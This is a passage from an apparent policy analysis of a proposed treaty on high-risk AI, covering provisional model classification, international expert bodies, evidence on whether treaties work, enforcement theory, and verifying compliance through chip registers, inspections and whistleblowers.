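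Even 90 days is long given the pace of AI development in 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. If Llerena's commission had voted on the day of the classification, its decision would have taken full effect on 30 November, or on 28 February 2027 under the 180-day rule. By the end of September, OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

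The treaty would therefore rely mainly on provisional classification, which would work only if somebody had the authority to act within days. A commission of 53 governments is poorly suited to that role. The treaty could instead let the expert agency impose a provisional tier that lapsed after, say, 60 days unless the commission confirmed it. Governments would keep the final decision, but a slow commission could not delay the first precautions.

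A more basic difference between drugs and models is that a molecule stays the same after the commission has classified it, while models keep changing. International votes on each version would soon fall behind. It would make more sense for the states to vote on the criteria for each tier, and for national authorities to apply them to individual models under the agency's supervision. The criteria would change perhaps once or twice a year, and existing treaty procedures can almost keep up with that pace.

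### A framework treaty with later protocols

States can also start with a framework treaty, which sets general aims and creates institutions, and update the regime later by adding protocols with specific duties. The ozone regime began this way with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which contained hardly any binding limits. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, after scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

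Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a related structure for AI, with a single framework instrument and six annexes, the first on testing frontier models. They argue that climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes. Two of their examples are less encouraging than they suggest. The 2018 compact on migration is not binding, and the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 could not open for signature until they had also agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, the most contentious subject.

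A framework treaty is easier to sign because it leaves the hard questions to later protocols. It would give experts a place to work and governments a reason to meet regularly. But each protocol needs its own ratifications, so routine updates would be slow. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate regime's first, was agreed in 1997 and entered into force only in 2005. A framework for AI should at least contain the adjustment procedure from the start, so that later annexes do not each require a new treaty.

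### The expert bodies that exist

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same country or employer. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military AI. It has no power to demand information from companies, and its findings do not trigger changes to any rules.

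The UN's AI panel works quickly for a global scientific body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and its biodiversity panel takes three. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It can also issue short thematic briefs between annual reports, although these receive less scientific scrutiny.

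The first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, appeared on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief finds that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities and that the governance problem is moving from models to agents. If that is right, tiers that list only models may miss part of the danger, because an agent's abilities also depend on the tools and access its operator gives it.

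The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has chosen caution over speed in its main reports. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Yet the panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A high standard of proof is right for a scientific survey that governments of every outlook must trust, but not for provisional control, which is meant to act before the evidence is complete.

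A second group writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's other co-chair, leads the group. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Between the two editions, the group published shorter updates because the field was changing too fast for an annual report to keep up. Like the UN panel, the group reviews the evidence and leaves policy to governments.

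The government institutes that test models also have an international network, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. Its members have run joint exercises to find out why different testers get different results from the same model. This work is closer to what a treaty would need than another survey of the literature. But China is not a member, and the network cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

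None of these bodies can move a model into a stricter tier. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to the call for an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Someone would first have to determine that a model had crossed a threshold, which requires expertise and access to the model. The UN's new forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, cannot provide the authority to reclassify models either. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a place for exchanging views and evidence, without a mandate to draft treaties.

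### Experts from the regulated companies

Much of the relevant expertise is in the companies that a treaty would regulate. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical skill to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind.

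Excluding industry specialists would protect the expert body's independence but deprive it of their knowledge. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel has long included specialists from industry, who knew which substitutes worked and how soon factories could adopt them. Some chemical companies stood to profit from selling those substitutes, which gave them a reason to help. AI companies have less to gain, though a developer with strong safeguards might welcome rules that burdened a careless rival.

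A sensible compromise is to let company staff give evidence and explain their systems, but not sign the assessment of their own or a competitor's model. Disclosing interests is not enough if the body's findings are binding. The agency would also need its own testers and a right to see developers' test results. Otherwise, even a fully independent panel would have to judge models on what companies chose to publish.

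### Governments that refuse to be bound

Governments may also refuse to let experts bind them. Lovelace, a US delegate, said of the UN panel that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, Inquirer reports. The US objected even though the panel has no authority, so a body that classified models would face much stronger resistance. Resistance can also continue after states themselves make a decision. In 2021 the CWC's parties decided that police could not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and Russia rejected the decision's legitimacy, according to Crowley and Dando.

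In all the systems described here, experts establish the facts and governments make the final decision by vote. The 1971 drug convention also lets a party opt out of some controls on a newly listed drug, as long as it keeps a minimum set. An opt-out would be riskier in an AI treaty, because the states most likely to use it are those with frontier developers.

Voting rules could offer reassurance instead. The original Montreal Protocol required a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances. According to The National, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If an AI treaty copied the Montreal rule but measured computing power rather than consumption, the United States alone could block any change. China would be very unlikely to sign,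 because it would have no such veto.

Requiring both countries' consent would be more realistic, but it would let either one protect its own companies by refusing to tighten a tier. The damage would be smaller if the veto applied only to permanent changes to the criteria. The agency could still impose short provisional controls under the existing criteria, and a government that wanted to lift them early would have to persuade the other parties to vote with it.

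## Whether treaties have their intended effects

Llerena's fifth feature is a record of producing intended effects. Unlike the others, it is an outcome, which drafters cannot guarantee with a clause. A new treaty has no record, so the feature is useful mainly for choosing which older treaties to copy. Even there it gives limited help, because Llerena found evidence on only five of his eleven treaties. The other six include all three drug conventions, from which he takes most of his proposed institutions for AI.

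*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some researchers divide a treaty's effects into outputs, outcomes and impacts. In the ozone regime, a national law against a refrigerant is an output, a factory that stops making it is an outcome, and the recovery of the ozone layer is an impact. For AI, outputs and outcomes would be fairly easy to observe, because anyone can see whether a country has passed a licensing law and auditors can see whether developers test their models. Impact would be much harder to observe, because the treaty would aim to prevent rare disasters, and twenty years without one could mean either that it had worked or that the danger had been exaggerated.

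### What the meta-analysis found

Llerena's general evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, meaning a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones. It screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. Of these, 82 had enough detail to combine, which produced 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and popular accounts sometimes mistakenly give that figure as the number analysed.

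The researchers classed each estimate by whether the effect advanced or worked against the treaty's purpose. A fall in child labour, for example, counts in favour of a treaty on children's rights. To compare different outcomes, they converted the estimates to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A small effect measured very precisely can have as high a Z-statistic as a large one, so the combined results are a better guide to the direction of treaties' effects than to their size.

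Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. This does not show that these treaties have no effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, acknowledges that many of them either failed or lack rigorous studies.

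The researchers then compared mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism.

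Treaties negotiated in small groups also did better than those negotiated among hundreds of countries, possibly because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where two countries matter far more than the rest. But the study excluded bilateral treaties, so its findings don't cover the Soviet-American arms agreements, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China.

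### How far to trust it

Later work largely supports the result on trade. Yotov and his co-authors (2025) collected 2,547 estimates of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, had affected trade. The average effect was positive and significant, but the estimates varied widely and depended strongly on how each study was done.

The classification of effects as "intended" is less convincing. According to Poirier and Hoffman, two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes were those of the GATT, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. Both results are welcome, but neither is a goal of the GATT, which is an agreement on tariffs.

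The most striking failure in the meta-analysis is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour and worse ratings from Amnesty International. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years, so a country could improve and still receive the same score. This may partly explain the worse ratings, but not the increase in child labour.

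Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, describe a statistical problem that affects many studies of this kind. The number of countries that have ratified a treaty usually rises every year, so anything else with a steady trend, such as income, will appear related to the treaty even if neither affects the other. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two of the 82 studies they reviewed at serious risk of bias, which looks lenient given this problem.

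### What the numbers say about weapons treaties

Poirier and Hoffman's brief reports a single average for all security treaties, so it cannot confirm Llerena's separate ratings for the BWC ("no") and the NPT ("mixed"). The NPT also shows how difficult it is to measure a security treaty's effect.

Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) point to the states that did not build nuclear weapons. In 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today, although dozens of states could build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, an American think tank. *The NPT*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the treaty the best historical example of many countries cooperating on a hard problem.

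The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined, which leaves researchers hardly any non-nuclear outsiders to compare with the members. The only parties that have nuclear weapons today are the five that the treaty allows to have them. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea withdrew. This could mean that the treaty works extremely well, or simply that governments that wanted the bomb stayed out.

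Statistical studies of the NPT have reached differing results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether the data could ever settle the question. In one of the more careful studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) accounted for each state's general willingness to join treaties and still found that parties to the NPT were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Llerena's description of the evidence as "mixed" is reasonable, though perhaps slightly harsh.

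### From "enforcement helped" to "AI needs enforcement"

Hoffman drew on the meta-analysis to argue, in a piece for Democracy Without Borders, that countries that want a treaty to matter will push for an enforcement mechanism. Applying this reasoning to AI requires four premises.

1. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms have produced more of their intended effects than treaties without them.
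2. The enforcement mechanisms caused the difference.
3. They would have a similar effect in a treaty on high-risk AI.
4. Nothing else in the treaty could do the same job.

If all four are true, an AI treaty needs an enforcement mechanism.

The observed difference is reasonably credible because the researchers planned the comparison in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, rather than picking it out afterwards from dozens of possible patterns. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the final definition is narrower and close to Llerena's. Hoffman and Poirier also say only that enforcement has the "potential" to improve treaties.

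It is uncertain whether the difference would carry over to AI. The result combines treaties on subjects as different as whaling and torture, and few of them restrained an industry that governments regard as vital to their power. The same analysis also found no benefit from oversight or transparency, even though enforcement depends on inspections or other ways of detecting breaches. The comparison is therefore probably too crude to show how these mechanisms work together, which is also a reason for caution about the enforcement result.

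The claim that only formal enforcement can make a treaty work is also doubtful, because trade and finance treaties succeeded without it. A likely reason is that trading partners can retaliate on their own by raising tariffs. Withholding chips or market access might work similarly for AI, even without a court to order it.

### Whether enforcement causes success

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument that high compliance is weak evidence of a treaty's effect, in their 1996 article "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States comply easily with shallow treaties because these require little change. A deep treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

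A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose a government would gain G from a breach, and faces a probability p of a penalty that costs it L. If nothing else matters to the government, it complies when

G < p × L.

Under a shallow treaty, a government gains almost nothing from a breach, so it complies even if the penalty is tiny. If a breach were worth $1 billion and the chance of punishment were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. For AI, the gain from a breach could be enormous, because a government may believe that a few months' lead in frontier models will decide an economic or military contest.

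This casts doubt on the second premise, that enforcement caused the difference. If governments accept deep obligations only when sanctions back them up, treaties with sanctions will show larger effects partly because they demand more. Adding a sanctions clause to a vague promise of "responsible AI" would not make the promise more demanding. The statistics therefore cannot show how much an enforcement clause adds. But the argument of Downs and his co-authors is itself a reason to want enforcement in any AI treaty that asks for real sacrifices, and a better one than the meta-analysis provides.

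Researchers have also disputed whether treaties appear effective because of who joins them. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rule had largely screened its members, attracting countries that would have behaved that way anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) responded in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not show that the treaty has no effect. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method. Kaplow (2015) adds that even treaties which only screen can be useful in combination, because governments can learn about each other's intentions from them. Because the disputed rule was financial, screening may have inflated results even in the area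 where the meta-analysis found treaties most successful.

Downs and his colleagues were answering a more optimistic school, whose main text was "On Compliance" (1993) by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The paper argues that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, a state lacks the money or skill to comply, or changes take longer than the treaty allowed. It holds that clearer rules, technical help and regular discussion do more about these problems than sanctions, which do little.

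Both views could be right about different countries in an AI treaty. Most governments would mainly need help, since they lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The United States and China have that expertise, and if either broke the rules on frontier training, it would probably do so deliberately. Enforcement therefore matters most for these two countries, but it would also be hardest to use against them.

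### Chemical weapons: destruction under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention led eight states to declare a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and destroy all of it, which OPCW inspectors had verified by July 2023. That total excludes undeclared weapons, including whatever Syria concealed. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 but was accused of the Novichok attack in Salisbury the following year.

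The United States would probably have destroyed most of its old stockpile even without the convention, because Congress had ordered this in 1985, partly to make way for a newer type of chemical weapon. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and relied partly on foreign governments to pay for its destruction plants, so without a treaty it would probably have kept much of its stockpile for longer. The convention probably made the clearest difference in India, which had not admitted to having chemical weapons until it declared them in 1997.

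The long American delay fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Destruction was expensive and technically difficult, and people living near the depots opposed incinerators. The other parties extended the deadline, and punishing the United States would hardly have sped up the work.

### Biological weapons: a secret programme under a ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary states. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. By the 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged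 the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not create the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, since Soviet work on germ weapons began in the 1920s and would probably have continued without a treaty. The BWC also did not disarm the Soviet Union's main rival, because President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The treaty may even have made the secret programme more attractive by making other states less likely to build one. It may also have discouraged undecided countries from developing such weapons. This is its main benefit, but it is harder to observe, and many of those countries probably had little military use for the weapons anyway.

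*Our WMD treaties are working* takes a more favourable view, arguing that the treaties against weapons of mass destruction have together curbed the spread and use of these weapons, though some have done more than others. That may be true of the group as a whole, but the BWC failed to stop the Soviet Union, which had the largest biological weapons programme. This was the kind of deliberate breach by a capable government that Downs and his colleagues had in mind. Writing a penalty into the treaty would have changed little, because without inspectors other governments could not prove what was happening. In the inequality above, p was close to zero, so even a very large L would not have deterred the Soviet leadership.

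### Ozone: a success with favourable conditions

The Montreal Protocol has the strongest record of the three. Countries have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The impact is also becoming visible in the ozone layer, which a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

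In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), assuming that production would have kept growing by three per cent a year. They found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Comparing the real world with this simulation probably overstates what the Montreal Protocol achieved, because governments would have reacted long before the damage went so far. The United States had already banned most aerosol cans that used CFCs in 1978. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the cuts in the late 1980s largely matched what countries would have chosen for themselves.

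Without the Protocol, rich countries would more likely have cut their use later and less completely, while developing countries, where demand for refrigerators was rising, would have expanded theirs. The Protocol's fund gave poorer countries a reason to join, and its restrictions on trade with outsiders penalized countries that stayed out. It therefore combined the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend with the penalties that Downs and his colleagues consider necessary, so it is difficult to say how much either contributed.

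The Montreal Protocol also addressed an unusually manageable problem. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases, and substitutes became available at a tolerable price. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a 2025 Nature commentary in which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems than those they now face. AI also has few leading producers, but nobody has a substitute for a frontier model that is equally capable and known to be safe. Until one exists, an AI treaty would require governments and companies to give up more than the Montreal Protocol did.

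## Detecting breaches

A penalty deters a government only in proportion to the chance of punishment (p in the inequality G < p × L), and nobody can punish a breach that goes unnoticed. Llerena's six features do little to raise p because they don't include verification.

Llerena covers part of the gap under accountability, with three kinds of mechanism. Transparency mechanisms require parties to report their activities, such as how many AI chips their companies own. Oversight mechanisms let others check those activities by reviewing documents or inspecting sites. Complaint mechanisms let a state, or sometimes a company or citizen, take a suspected breach to a body that must consider it. The three depend on each other, because governments can file false reports if nobody inspects, inspectors have little idea where to start without reports, and complainants need evidence to support their accusations.

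*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares verification to a tax audit. Employers withhold most income tax before anyone can evade it, but auditors still have to look for what withholding missed. Without verification, the paper argues, enforcement invites covert evasion.

Speed matters as well as probability. Suppose a secret breach is worth g to a government for each month it lasts, other states discover it after T months, and discovery then costs the government C in penalties and in its rivals' lost restraint. It does better by complying when

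g × T < C.

If a breach is worth $1 billion a month to the violator and being discovered costs it $6 billion, cheating pays whenever discovery takes longer than six months. The IAEA therefore sets its inspectors targets, such as detecting the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. Governments have not agreed on any such target for AI. A large training run may take about three months, and once it ends the developer has the weights, so inspectors who needed a year could prove a breach but not prevent it.

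Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. How much verification this restraint requires depends on what each government fears. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI can tolerate poor information about its rival because it gains little from building a dangerous model first, whereas one that mainly fears losing the race needs early warning of a breach.

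### Chemical weapons: routine visits and an unused power

Each year, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare the chemicals and plants that exceed the limits in its schedules, and OPCW inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. In a normal year they carry out about 240 industry inspections across nearly 5,000 eligible sites. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, but inspectors visit the more dangerous Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites much more often.

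For more serious suspicions, the CWC allows challenge inspections. Any party can request one at any site, declared or not, in another party's territory, and that party has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any treaty, but no party has ever used it.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably for political reasons. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and can expect the accused state to request one in return. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. The power to request inspections may still deter some cheating, but the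 longer governments go without using it, the more hostile the first request will seem.

An AI treaty could give each party a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that it can use without accusing another party of a breach. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on these terms. But such a system can collapse quickly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could any longer confirm that the other was doing so.

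### Biological weapons: the inspectors who never came

Between 1995 and 2001, the BWC's parties negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and plants, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations never resumed. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the country's biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets.

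The first half of that objection was partly right, because the equipment for making vaccines and biological weapons is so similar. But inspectors who catch only some violations still raise the probability of detection above zero, and they would have made it harder for a government to explain away an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk.

The working group that the parties created in 2022 has reopened the question of verification. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, but its mandate allows it to continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how the system would work.

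Software could plausibly search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for activity that does not match what a country reports. But it would have little to compare its findings with, because annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are voluntary in practice and many parties do not send them. No one would have the right to visit a laboratory that the software flagged. The BWC's main problem is a shortage of evidence, which better analysis cannot fix. Russia and China would also have reason to doubt a system that an American company had trained.

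Parties to the BWC can still complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, over its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. Even if a majority had supported one, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an AI treaty that copied this procedure would let each of them block investigations of itself. A complaint should go first to the treaty's own body, with a deadline for the accused party to answer. Under the CWC, a party has ten days to respond to another party's request for clarification.

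### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered. They had followed the rules of the time, which in practice meant checking that Iraq's declaration was correct, with little means of checking that it was complete.

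The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that each state can make with the agency. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on producing nuclear fuel and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

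Even with stronger powers, inspectors often need someone to tell them where to look. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found Iran in breach. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors have also made discoveries themselves, as in 1992, when the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

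The main lesson of Iraq for an AI treaty is that inspectors should not be limited to the sites a government declares. A treaty that required governments to list their data centres, and let inspectors visit only those, would recreate the system that failed in Iraq.

| Regime | Transparency | Oversight | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | yearly declarations by every party | routine inspections, plus challenge inspections | a party must answer within ten days |
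| BWC | annual reports, which many parties do not send | none | consultations, or the Security Council |
| NPT with the Additional Protocol | declarations of material, research and equipment | inspections, samples and access to undeclared places | the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council |
| New START, until Russia's suspension | regular exchanges of data | up to 18 inspections a year, plus satellites | a joint commission, by consensus |
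| US-China AI incident channel | warnings of incidents, still undefined | none | none |

The US-China channel is more like the BWC than like the regimes with inspectors. The War on the Rocks article *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, and notes that it has no verification or enforcement mechanism. The channel may still be useful in an emergency.

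### How many chips an inspector has to find

Most plans for verifying an AI treaty rely on chips, because inspectors can measure computing power and, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the training run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In real training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time one chip contributes

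(4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320.

At around $30,000 each, 32,000 chips cost nearly $1 billion. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. They need a large building and a major grid connection. The 320 chips cost about $10 million and draw under half a megawatt, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply. Several American universities had nearly that many H100s in 2024.

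An agency could hope to know every site in the world capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months. At 10²⁴ FLOP, there would be too many sites to track, including universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies. Miotti's draft treaty sets its prohibition at this lower level, which would make it hard to negotiate and very hard to verify.

The agency would also be able to detect less over time, because better algorithms and faster chips would reduce the number of chips that a given model needs. Newer chips each do more work, so a register should record total computing capacity as well as the number of chips. Chip-based verification is a way to control the most expensive models for some years, during which the parties would have to develop other methods.

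These limits favour a narrow treaty at first. The Indian Express column on China recommends inspections on the IAEA model for only the most capable systems, with looser arrangements for the rest. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent for fitting an obligation to what states can check. Daley (2026) begins his warnings about AI in *Proving the Negative* with that negotiation. By early 1963, the two sides' only remaining disagreement over a complete ban was the number of on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and underground tests continued for decades.

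### Sources of evidence about AI

Two studies from 2023 shaped much of the later work. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a system for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips that perform them. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking such rules would be comparable to those that nuclear inspectors had managed.

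Reporting is the simplest source of information. Chip makers would report their sales, owners would report their data centres, and an international register would combine the two. Under the drug conventions, which already work somewhat like this, governments send the International Narcotics Control Board estimates of the drugs they will need and statistics on what they made, traded and used, and the board looks for discrepancies. A chip register could similarly compare a manufacturer's sales with its customers' declarations. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose tracking chips through every change of owner and requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities.

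A register is easier to start at the factory, because few factories make advanced chips. START I, the 1991 predecessor to New START, placed inspectors permanently outside certain missile plants, where they could examine every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles and Nvidia alone sells millions a year, so inspectors would have to rely on production records and serial numbers. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further by allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could contribute to a superintelligent system if unsupervised, and by placing them under international supervision. That would simplify verification, but only after almost every country with a chip industry had joined.

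Inspectors visiting a data centre can confirm that the chips are in their registered locations, but can learn little about how they have been used. Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, while the developer kept a detailed record of the training. Inspectors could later check that the fingerprints matched the record and that the training run followed the rules.

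Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a random sample of a site's chips. If a tenth of the chips had taken part in the run, the chance that a sample of 30 would include at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. This assumes that the chips' records are reliable, and ensuring that is the difficult engineering problem.

Whistleblowers could reveal breaches that chips don't record, such as a manager's order to skip a safety test. Llerena mentions a suggestion by Urbina and colleagues for a hotline to regulators, and thinks every country with high-risk developers could be required to provide a way to report breaches. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, proposes that employees of frontier companies be able to report dangers to the government without fear of retaliation. California's 2025 law on frontier models already protects some of these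 employees. After November's congressional elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that whistleblower protection might win enough votes to override a presidential veto, though he called the evidence less clear than for some other measures.

Whistleblowing would probably expose American breaches more often than Chinese ones. An engineer in California can speak to a journalist or a senator, but an engineer in China who reported a secret state project to a foreign body would risk a long prison sentence. American negotiators might see whistleblower rules as a concession and ask for more inspections in return. An international channel that accepted confidential reports would reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

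Governments would also use their own intelligence. Satellites can detect large new buildings and their cooling equipment, and customs data can reveal unusual purchases. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring, and an AI treaty could easily include the same promise. Most countries have no such satellites and would depend on what the major powers chose to tell them, which is a good reason to have an independent agency that can test accusations. In early 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of this, and the claim proved false.

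Several imperfect sources can together give a reasonable chance of detection. If four independent sources each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The true figure would be lower because the sources would not be fully independent. A government that obstructs inspectors is also likely to intimidate whistleblowers.

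### What could work now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They could check some agreements with existing hardware, but others would require major investment in new equipment.

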